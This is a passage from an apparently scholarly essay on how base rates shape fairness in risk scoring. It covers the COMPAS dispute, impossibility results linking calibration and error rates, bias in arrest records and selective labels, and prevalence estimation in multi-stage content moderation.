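The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap the base rates explain. If the label had been as precise for white defendants as for Black defendants, and had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, white defendants' lower base rate alone would have given them a false positive rate of about 27 per cent. Their actual rate was 23 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Black defendants.

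Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people at fault have the same average score in both groups, and people not at fault have the same average score in both groups. The last two conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

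The proof starts from calibration. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them are at fault, and their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every score, so a group's average score must equal its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people not at fault and y the average score of people at fault. Then:

**(1 − p) × x + p × y = p**, and therefore **x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)**

If a calibrated score averages 0.6 for people at fault in both groups, it must average 0.40 for people not at fault in a group with a base rate of 50 per cent, and 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 30 per cent. Both averages can be the same across groups only if the base rates are equal or the score is always right, giving 1 to everyone at fault and 0 to everyone else.

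Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Researchers had found similar conflicts in educational and employment tests by the 1970s, so the problem isn't limited to software.

### Unequal error rates without unfairness

If two proposed requirements of fairness can't both be met, one could conclude either that fair prediction is impossible or that at least one of them isn't a requirement. The philosopher Hedden (2021) argues for the second view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, using an example about coins.

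Everyone receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then enters one of two rooms at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to predict heads if the labelled chance is above one half. This method ignores the rooms, and no method could do better. Yet with the coins in the table, and outcomes that match the labelled chances, it makes far more mistakes in Room B.

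| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Hedden tests eleven statistical criteria of fairness with an example in which Room A has clear cases and Room B has marginal ones. The prediction method in the example violates every criterion except calibration, even though the two rooms have equal base rates. He concludes that, of these criteria, only calibration could be necessary for a fair prediction.

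The example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Hedden accepts that it is less effective against critics of COMPAS. Rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect which coin a person gets, whereas race has influenced people's housing, employment and contact with the police. He also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of hidden unfairness. When a fair prediction leads to unjust results, he would rather change social conditions or how officials use the prediction than the prediction itself.

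Calibration has its own drawback, which is that it can require judging people by their group. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in one room land heads 10 per cent of the time and those in the other 30 per cent. The only calibrated method is then to judge people by their room. Hedden leans towards accepting this and giving up the idea that a fair method must ignore group membership. That position faces the same objection as judging one prisoner in Nesson's yard by what the others did.

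A score can also be calibrated for one set of groups and not for another. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men whom COMPAS rated high risk were rearrested within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. Black and white defendants rated high risk were rearrested at about the same rate. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. The philosopher Lily Hu points out that only a score that predicts perfectly is calibrated for every possible group.

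Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates by considering what a court would have to do to achieve them. He imagines organisers of a caving trip who must exclude anyone over six feet tall but know only the length of people's strides. A given stride is equally good evidence of height for men and women. If the organisers exclude everyone whose stride exceeds a certain length, then of the people short enough to go, they might wrongly exclude 40 of 80 men and 20 of 100 women. These rates, 50 and 20 per cent, differ because more men are tall, not because the rule overestimates men's height. To equalise them, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

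Similarly, if a court used different COMPAS cut-offs to equalise false positive rates, at some scores it would detain white defendants and release Black defendants who were equally likely to be rearrested. Long adds that if the score decided who received a cash grant for people at high risk, equalising false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for Black applicants. In his view, a fair procedure sets its threshold to give proper weight to the interests of everyone it might misjudge. With a calibrated score, that threshold represents the same risk in each group.

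Long overstates one step when he says that a calibrated score with a single cut-off must produce a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. If Room A instead had ten coins that land heads 90 per cent of the time and ten that land heads 30 per cent of the time, its base rate would be 60 per cent, higher than Room B's. But the method would wrongly predict heads for only one of the eight people who get tails, a false positive rate of 12.5 per cent, against 40 per cent in Room B. Long's rule is a good guide where risk is spread similarly in both groups, as height is, but the false positive rate depends on the spread as well as the average.

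### What error rates can still reveal

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Hellman (2020) argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. If a score means the same for both groups, a judge knows what to believe about the person who has it. Fairness concerns how the judge should treat that person, and Hellman assesses this by the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She treats a difference between groups in this ratio as a sign that the data may be biased or that the tool may be adding to an earlier injustice, without saying that the difference is unfair in itself.

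In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King argued in 2025 that a difference between groups in this ratio is evidence that a decision-maker cares less about one group.

A difference in base rates can produce this evidence without any lack of care. In the earlier example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, the ratio is 1.0 in the first group and 0.43 in the second, though precision and the false negative rate are identical. By the cost rule, a court that applies one threshold to a calibrated score weighs the two kinds of mistake against each other in the same way for everybody. An unequal ratio is therefore a good reason to inspect the data and the threshold, but it doesn't show that either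 is flawed.

Hellman's remedy would reduce mistakes for everyone by having developers use race to decide which other facts a tool should count. If unstable housing predicted reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones, the tool would count it only for white defendants. Many developers assume that American anti-discrimination law forbids this, but Hellman argues that it often doesn't.

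Chouldechova gives a more direct reason to care about error rates, which is that they determine who bears the penalty. If a higher-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for people who would not have reoffended is that amount multiplied by their group's false positive rate. Suppose the label adds 100 days in jail. On the COMPAS figures, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of 45 extra days and white defendants 23. Nobody in either group has done anything to deserve the extra time, which remains a serious objection to detaining people on a score, even if the score is as fair as Hedden's coin reader. A smaller penalty would reduce the inequality without changing the score. If the label added ten days, the gap would be about two days.

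### Base rate tracking

Weakly calibrated scores can exaggerate the difference in risk between two groups. Suppose that, in both groups, 40 per cent of people who score 0.2 reoffend, and 50 per cent of people who score 0.8 do. In the first group, nine in ten people score 0.8 and the rest score 0.2. In the second group, nine in ten score 0.2 and the rest score 0.8. Each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, but the average scores are 0.74 and 0.26, while the base rates are 49 and 41 per cent.

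In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking to rule this out. It requires that the gap between two groups' average scores equal the gap between their base rates. In the example the average scores differ by 48 points and the base rates by 8, so the tool fails. Full calibration guarantees base rate tracking, because each group's calibrated scores average to its base rate. Base rate tracking does not guarantee calibration, since adding the same amount to everyone's score breaks calibration but leaves the gap between groups unchanged. Eva's *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024) relates the criterion to a different tradition, in which fairness means treating similar individuals similarly.

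In *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Crespo, Rando and colleagues used four measures of how far ethnic groups' average COMPAS scores depart from their rates of reoffending. They found significant deviations on all four and concluded that supporters of base rate tracking have good reason to worry about racial bias. ProPublica's counts also show a deviation if the higher-risk label is treated as a forecast. COMPAS gave that label to 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants, a gap of 24 points, while their rearrest rates differed by 12 points.

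That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because any cut-off can exaggerate a difference. A tool that gave every Black defendant a score of 51 per cent and every white defendant 39 per cent would be calibrated and would track the base rates exactly. Yet a cut-off of 50 per cent would label every Black defendant and no white defendant higher risk. Base rate tracking is a sensible check on scores, but it can't guarantee that verdicts based on them will be proportionate.

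The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Eva's criterion requires different scores wherever base rates differ, although fairness sometimes means ignoring such differences. Airports, for example, screen everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. But this is an objection to unequal treatment, and an airport can screen every bag without believing that all passengers are equally risky.

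Eva's criterion is weaker than calibration, so it might have been compatible with equal error rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that it is not, except where base rates are equal or the score is perfect. Let a be the average score of people not at fault, and b the average amount by which the scores of people at fault fall short of 1. If a and b are the same in both groups, then:

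**gap in average scores = (1 − a − b) × gap in base rates**

If a and b are both 0.3, a group with a base rate of 50 per cent has an average score of 0.50, and a group with a base rate of 30 per cent has an average score of 0.42. A 20-point gap in base rates becomes an 8-point gap in average scores. The two gaps are equal only if a and b are both zero, which means perfect prediction. Eva suggested a variation that requires the *ratio* of average score to base rate to be equal, but it leads to the same result.

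### Weaker criteria

Someone who insists on equal error rates can still require a weaker condition than base rate tracking. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one called Spanning, which requires only that a group's base rate lie between its lowest and highest scores. If 25 per cent of a group are at fault, for example, a tool that scores everyone in the group above 25 per cent violates Spanning.

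Scores can span the base rates while error rates are equal across groups. In one of their examples, the first group has three people, two of them at fault, and the second has four, two of them at fault. A tool that flags one of the people at fault in each group and nobody else has a false negative rate of 50 per cent and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. Its verdicts, treated as scores of 0 and 1, also span the base rates.

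The drawback is that Spanning is easy to satisfy. Any group in which one person scores 0 and another scores 1 meets it, whatever the others score. Nielsen and Stewart call it a weak criterion and don't claim that it is enough for fairness.

Stewart and colleagues mention another proposal, which is to require that the score be calibrated and that the verdicts based on it have equal error rates. Both requirements can be met, but where risk is spread similarly in both groups, this means using a different cut-off for each and so treating equally risky people differently. That may be worth doing when the penalty is small or to correct a past injustice, but it is harder to defend to someone who is jailed because their group has the lower cut-off.

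Adding criteria won't settle the matter either. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a tool can pass any finite list of tests like these and still fail another. They also show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet more than one of three common requirements: the same spread of scores in both groups, equal error rates at every cut-off, and the same meaning for each score. However, they treat every difference between the groups' data as unfairness, and by that standard the coin reader would be unfair too, along with any biased tool.

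### Assuming the same base rate for everyone

Someone uncomfortable with group base rates might prefer to assume that fault is equally common in every group. To see the effect, suppose a test comes back positive for 70 per cent of people at fault and 30 per cent of everyone else, in both of two equally large groups. Half of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B are at fault. One judge uses each group's own base rate, and another uses the overall rate of 40 per cent for both. Each judge finds against anyone whose probability of fault, given the test result, is above 60 per cent.

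| | Each group's own base rate | 40 per cent for both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given after a positive test | A: 70%, B: 50% | A: 61%, B: 61% |
| Real share at fault after a positive test | A: 70%, B: 50% | A: 70%, B: 50% |
| Average probability given | A: 50%, B: 30% | A: 42%, B: 38% |
| False positive rate | A: 30%, B: 0% | A: 30%, B: 30% |
| False negative rate | A: 30%, B: 100% | A: 30%, B: 30% |
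| Precision | A: 70%, B: no adverse verdicts | A: 70%, B: 50% |

Using one base rate for everyone makes the error rates equal, but the probabilities are no longer calibrated within either group. The average scores differ by about 3 points although the base rates differ by 20. Precision is lower in Group B, where half of the people the judge finds against are innocent. The single rate harms members of Group B, the group with less fault, because it leads the judge to overstate their probability of fault. Starting at even odds for everyone would also make the error rates equal, but it would overstate that probability even more.

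Even the equal error rates depend on the test being equally strong evidence in both groups, which the COMPAS label was not. A judge who knew the label's likelihood ratio for each group and started every defendant at even odds would put the chance of rearrest at 62 per cent for a Black defendant labelled higher risk and 69 per cent for a white one. The actual rearrest rates were 63 and 59 per cent. Starting at even odds, which was meant to remove a racial difference, would have reversed it and widened it from 4 points to 7.

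The choice between calibration and equal error rates is closely related to the choice of a prior. Using each group's real rate as the prior gives calibrated probabilities, while using one prior for all holds everybody to the same standard of evidence. The real rates serve a judge better for a forecast such as a bail score, but Kaplow's and Sullivan's arguments favour one standard for everybody in a verdict on a past act.

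A common base rate may be more accurate than the recorded rates for each group. The COMPAS figures count arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the 12-point gap in rearrests reflects a difference in policing, not crime. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data had inflated the figures, though it hardly affected the error rates.

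## How the frequency of fault is measured, and how the figure goes wrong

A judge who wants to start from the real frequency of fault usually has to take it from records kept for another purpose. Those records can contain mistakes, as ProPublica's COMPAS data did. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein traces the error to a cutoff date that ProPublica applied to only some people. ProPublica had arrest data up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if COMPAS had scored them by 1 April 2014. It dropped people with later scores who had not been rearrested, but kept 998 who had. This gave a two-year reoffending rate of 45.1 per cent (3,251 of 7,214 people). Without the 998, the rate is 36.2 per cent (2,253 of 6,216).

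The mistake inflated the base rate but hardly affected the strength of a COMPAS label as evidence. COMPAS had labelled 32.3 per cent of the people without a rearrest as higher risk, and Barenstein's correction left that figure unchanged because it removed only people who had been rearrested. The 998 people removed had much the same scores as the other reoffenders, so the false negative rate barely changed. The label's likelihood ratio is about 1.9 in both versions, but its precision falls from 61 to 52 per cent after the correction. Researchers had reused the file in many studies without noticing the error, and Northpointe missed it when it analysed the same data in its own defence.

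### Arrests in place of offences

The corrected figure still counts arrests, so estimating offences from it requires knowing what share of offences lead to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) estimates that share for violent crime, using incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. The analysis covers only incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white, which left nearly 3.5 million.

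| Offence | Share ending in arrest, white offenders | Share ending in arrest, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Suppose 10 per cent of released people in each of two groups commit one robbery, and police arrest the robbers at the rates in the table. The records will show robbery rates of 3.6 and 1.9 per cent, so one group will look almost twice as dangerous as the other.

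Overall, Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested, and much of this gap reflects where people live. In Memphis, police made arrests in 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the figures were 54 and 57 per cent. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

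Researchers cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop. A rearrest rate for all offences, like the one for COMPAS, therefore combines errors that may run in opposite directions. The rates in the table are also probably too high, because they cover only crimes that police knew about.

Some evidence supports using arrests for violent offences to make broad comparisons between races. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) cites research showing that the racial mix of people arrested for these offences is in line with victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. This evidence is less helpful to a court in Memphis that uses a figure from elsewhere, or to anyone estimating the risk of rape, where about three in four recorded offences lead to no arrest.

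### Defendants whom no judge releases

Another gap in bail records, already seen in Pennington County, is that they show outcomes only for people whom a court released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using bail, where the judge's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome that a risk tool is supposed to predict.

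Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit a crime if released. A court detains half of those 200 and a tenth of the other 800. It releases 820 people, and 100 of them commit a crime. The base rate in its records is therefore 12 per cent, but the true rate is 20 per cent. The better the judges are at spotting risk, the more the records understate the true rate. From the records alone, the court can say only that the rate for all 1,000 lies between 10 per cent, if none of the 180 in jail would have offended, and 28 per cent, if all of them would have.

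Comparing judges can narrow that range. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) explains how much can be learned when judges differ in leniency and each sees the same mix of defendants. The most lenient judge leaves the fewest outcomes unknown. If that judge detained only 50 of the 1,000 and 175 of the other 950 reoffended, the rate would lie between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent. But the data contain no outcomes for people whom no judge releases.

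Disagreement among judges over how to rank defendants is useful because a judge who is stricter overall may still release someone whom the most lenient judge would have held. If judges ranked defendants in the same order and differed only in strictness, every judge would detain the people whom the most lenient judge detains, so nobody would see what those people would have done if released.

Other researchers fill the gap with a statistical model. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, estimated the error rates of risk tools and judges together. They put judges' rate of wrongful detention at 39.7 per cent for white defendants and 51.4 per cent for Black defendants. If that is right, the records leave out a larger share of Black than of white defendants who would have caused no trouble.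 Other things being equal, this makes released Black defendants look riskier than they would if the court were even-handed. The estimate depends on the model, though, since nobody can check what a person in jail would have done.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Police find many offences only where they patrol, so last year's patrols influence the records that guide this year's. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) with an urn of red balls for one area and black balls for another, in proportion to past recorded crime. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the city's only officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

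If a visit turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time in one area and 11 per cent in the other, then under the urn model the officer goes to the second area every day in the long run. If both areas have the same rate, the long-run split of visits is random, and its odds depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Estimates of actual drug use implied that one of them should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but the model ended up sending every patrol there. Adding crimes that residents had reported, which don't depend on patrols, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

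Their remedy is to discard some of what the patrols find. If police go to one area on 90 per cent of days, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other area. With this rule, the simulated patrols settled close to the correct shares. But the model assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulate Bogotá without that assumption. Districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their real crime rate.

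Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with the older practice of sending officers wherever recorded crime is highest. Both produced feedback loops. The software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the loop led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods.

These are simulations, so they show how a loop can arise but not how large it is in any real city. Semsar and colleagues also cite a randomised trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine the effects of years of use.

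### Sampling by views

A platform is better placed than a police force to measure how often people break its rules, because it can inspect a random sample of all posts, including those nobody has reported. Pinterest has done this daily for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence as the share of views that go to posts breaking a given rule. If one of 1,000 posts breaks the rule and gets 5,000 of their 100,000 views, prevalence is 5 per cent.

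The share of views that go to bad posts is a good measure of what users see, but it can be a poor prior for judging a post. If one bad post among 1,000 gets one in 20 of the views, a moderator who picks a post at random still has only a one in 1,000 chance of picking the bad one. The right base rate depends on how cases reach the judge.

Violations are so rare that a plain random sample would contain very few. Pinterest therefore picks posts with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from its safety software. It then weights each post to cancel the effect of the score, so a post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations in a sample of the same size. If the risk scores get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

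An LLM then labels the sampled posts, and Pinterest's policy experts check its work. The company keeps the resulting prevalence levels secret, but Dobi and colleagues say that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would be a poor substitute for sampling.

### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

An LLM that labels posts makes mistakes, and these can distort the count badly. Sensitivity is one minus the labeller's false negative rate, and specificity is one minus its false positive rate. The share of cases that it flags, called the apparent rate, is:

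**apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The detector described earlier, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, flags 5.85 per cent of posts when 1 per cent break the rules. The correction gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, or 1 per cent. A platform that used the uncorrected 5.85 per cent as its prior would calculate a 53 per cent chance that a flagged post broke the rules, when the correct figure is 15 per cent.

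Even a much better labeller can still greatly overestimate the rate of violations when they are rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of views go to violating posts and the labeller's false positive rate is also 0.1 per cent, about half of the views it flags are of innocent posts. In a million views, 1,000 are of violating posts, and the labeller wrongly flags 999 of the rest. If it catches 900 of the 1,000, the apparent rate is 0.19 per cent, which is 90 per cent too high. Missed violations distort the estimate less, since missing a tenth of them lowers it by only a tenth of the true rate. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to the LLM mainly to avoid false positives.

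The correction needs accurate error rates, and very small rates are hard to estimate. Suppose the labeller wrongly flags one innocent post in 1,000 on average, but people check 1,000 innocent posts and find that it flagged two. They will estimate a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent, and the corrected prevalence in the last example will come out slightly below zero. Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure, and applies the formula when the estimated false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

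Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour another method, prediction-powered inference. People label a random part of the data, work out how much the LLM overcounts there, and subtract that amount from the LLM's rate on the rest. The paper proves that in large samples this gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan-Gladen formula.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, had an LLM look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 incident logs from a British police force, then reviewed 250 passages themselves and adjusted the totals. The correction cut the share of incidents with signs of substance misuse from 12.8 to 5.0 per cent, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7 to 2.9 per cent. The LLM had been treating people in hotels or hospitals as homeless. Substance misuse and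 homelessness are not faults, but the same method could overcount faults too.

The force's own records were no better guide. Control-room staff had flagged 34 incidents for substance misuse, but the LLM found strong evidence of it in seven and no evidence in 11. Relins and Birks acknowledge that staff may have known things that were not in the logs.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the labeller is equally reliable on every case. Suppose the most popular 1 per cent of posts get half of all views, and the labeller wrongly flags 1 per cent of them but only 0.1 per cent of other posts. Checking posts at random gives a false positive rate of about 0.11 per cent, but the rate by views is 0.55 per cent. With a true prevalence of 0.1 per cent and a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the apparent prevalence is 0.64 per cent. The formula reduces this only to 0.59 per cent, almost six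 times the true figure. Pinterest avoids the problem by choosing the posts for human checking in the same way as the main sample.

Arrest records fail for the same reason. One could treat arrest as a test for offending, with the share of offences that lead to arrest as its sensitivity. Suppose 10 per cent of released people in both Memphis and Nashville commit one simple assault. At the arrest rates above, 2.6 per cent would be arrested in Memphis and 5.4 per cent in Nashville. If police never arrest the wrong person, the formula divides each figure by the sensitivity. Using an average of 40 per cent for both cities gives 6.5 and 13.5 per cent, so Nashville's rate of offending appears to be about twice Memphis's when the two are equal.

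When a judge flags nothing, the apparent rate is zero, and the formula can't return anything above zero, whatever sensitivity one enters. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The chatbot's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 separate defects. This was partly due to a design error. An LLM judge often noted a suspected bug, but the check ignored its notes and failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A platform whose software never acts on some type of abuse would get the same uninformative zero.

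Correcting a model's reading errors cannot recover facts missing from the records. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports. Measured against human readers, its sensitivity was 99.9 per cent and its specificity almost perfect. The corrected total was 5,467 crashes. Yet birth statistics imply that the reports mention, at best, 3.09 per cent of the pregnant drivers expected in a year. Officers were far more likely to note a pregnancy if the driver was hurt.

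### Do unreliable records justify even odds?

A system that takes its prior from biased records can pass a calibration test and still be wrong about conduct, because developers usually test it against the same kind of records. In the robbery example, a tool could give one group a risk of 3.6 per cent and the other 1.9 per cent, and later arrests would match both figures, even though the real rate of robbery is 10 per cent in each group.

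Assuming even odds avoids relying on police data, but it is still a guess at the base rate, and often a worse one. Suppose a platform knows only that between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent of its posts break the rules. If the earlier detector flags a post, the probability of a violation is between 1.8 and 8.3 per cent, whereas assuming even odds would give 95 per cent.

Assuming even odds also gives poor estimates for COMPAS, where the base rates are much higher. As calculated earlier, it puts the chance of rearrest after a higher-risk label at 62 per cent for Black defendants and 69 per cent for white defendants. In Barenstein's corrected data, the shares actually rearrested are 55 and 49 per cent. The error for white defendants is 20 percentage points, twice the error produced by ProPublica's inflated base rates.

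The case for even treatment is stronger for deciding where to look than for estimating guilt. Ensign and colleagues point out that an officer who went to a randomly chosen area each day would eventually learn the true crime rates. This supports searching every area equally hard, but it doesn't support presuming that half the people searched are guilty.

A judge who has only a range for the base rate can use sensitivity analysis, as in the *Boyd* paternity case. If the platform above removes posts only when it is 90 per cent sure, a post with a single flag falls far short at either end of the range, so the uncertainty about the base rate doesn't matter. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2,000 gives a probability of 67 per cent at the low end and 91 per cent at the high end, so the platform needs a better sample, or more evidence about the post, before it removes it.

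## Content moderation, where violations are rare

When violations are very rare, a platform has difficulty getting a better sample or more evidence about a post. OpenAI had this problem when it built the classifier behind its moderation service, which scores text for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 0.04 per cent of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent contained hateful threats. A developer who labelled 10,000 random prompts would expect to find four about self-harm and one or two hateful threats.

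OpenAI therefore searched for violations. The latest version of the classifier scored a large random batch of live messages, and people labelled some chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The team tested the method in three rounds, each picking about 2,000 messages out of 500,000. About 40 per cent of the picked messages broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4 per cent of messages picked purely at random. Hateful threats appeared in 0.67 per cent of the picked messages and 0.03 per cent of the random ones, though the lower figure is uncertain because it represents only about two messages out of 6,000.

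Training data with too many violations can teach a classifier to treat innocent words as suspicious. OpenAI trained its models partly on public datasets, in which 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants" broke the rules. The models sometimes labelled the phrase hateful on its own. OpenAI reduced such errors by adding 69,000 artificial examples, some of which applied the same insult to an ethnic group and to a harmless object.

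### One message, stage by stage

Large AI companies now check messages in stages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small, fast classifiers pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of total computing power. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the company's open reasoning model.

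The security company NeuralTrust describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, in which a fast classifier checks every conversation for cyber or biological content and a reasoning model can then block the reply. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes combining automated systems with human review.

Suppose a platform receives 10 million messages, of which 2,000 (0.02 per cent) are hateful threats, close to the rate OpenAI found. One message reads "You lot won't be here much longer". It could be a threat to a minority family or a joke to colleagues who are about to retire. The error rates below are invented to show how the probability that the message is a hateful threat changes as it moves through the system.

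The first classifier catches 95 per cent of threats and flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 95. When it flags the message, the probability that the message is a threat rises to 1.9 per cent. A stronger model then reads the message with the surrounding conversation and the platform's rules. It passes on 90 per cent of the threats it sees and 2 per cent of the harmless messages. If it passes this one on, the probability rises to 46 per cent. Human reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the threats they see and 5 per cent of the harmless messages. If a reviewer confirms this one, the probability rises to 94 per cent, and the platform removes the message and may suspend its writer.

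| Stage | Messages arriving | Threats among them | Base rate on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| Stronger model | 101,880 | 1,900 | 1.9% |
| Human reviewer | 3,710 | 1,710 | 46% |
| Action | 1,639 | 1,539 | 94% |

A prior that is right for one stage is badly wrong for the next. If the stronger model used a prior of 0.02 per cent, the share of threats among random messages, it would put the probability that a message it flagged was a threat at 0.9 per cent instead of 46, and a system acting on that figure would let nearly every threat through. Conversely, a reviewer used to finding threats in nearly half the queue, who kept that prior when checking random messages, would be 94 per cent sure of each message flagged as a threat, when only 0.4 per cent of those verdicts would be right. A language model that receives only a message and a rule has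 no information about which queue the message came from, so the developer has to state the base rate or set a separate threshold for each stage.

A reviewer should also count the earlier flags only once. If the reviewer starts at 46 per cent because two systems have flagged the message, that estimate already accounts for the flags, so they are not a further reason for suspicion. A juror who starts from the conviction rate similarly counts evidence twice.

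The error rates also need measuring at each stage, because the harmless messages that reach the reviewer are the ones two systems have already wrongly flagged. They will include quotations, song lyrics and dark jokes. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of them instead of 5, the platform would act against 400 harmless messages instead of 100, and precision would fall from 94 to 79 per cent. Missed threats also accumulate across the stages. Each stage misses at most a tenth of the threats that reach it, but together they miss 461 of the 2,000, or 23 per cent.

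### Precision in tests and on live traffic

Published tests of moderation models often report precision on a mix of cases that differs from live traffic. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that researchers at Meta trained on production data for three kinds of policy violation. On one task, their best version of a small model caught 71 per cent of violations with 54 per cent precision. The results table does not give the share of violations in the test set. The next table shows what that recall and precision would imply for test sets with different shares of violations, if 0.1 per cent of live posts broke the rule.

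| If violations made up this share of the test | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Precision on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10.6 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 116 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,173 | 54% |

The same score can be hardly better than guessing on a test with an even mix of violations and acceptable content, but very good on a test with 0.1 per cent violations. The share of violations also affects the choice of cut-off. Liu and colleagues set theirs on a validation set to meet a target for precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) or recall (the share of violations caught). A cut-off chosen for 90 per cent precision will achieve it on live traffic only if violations are as common there as in the validation set.

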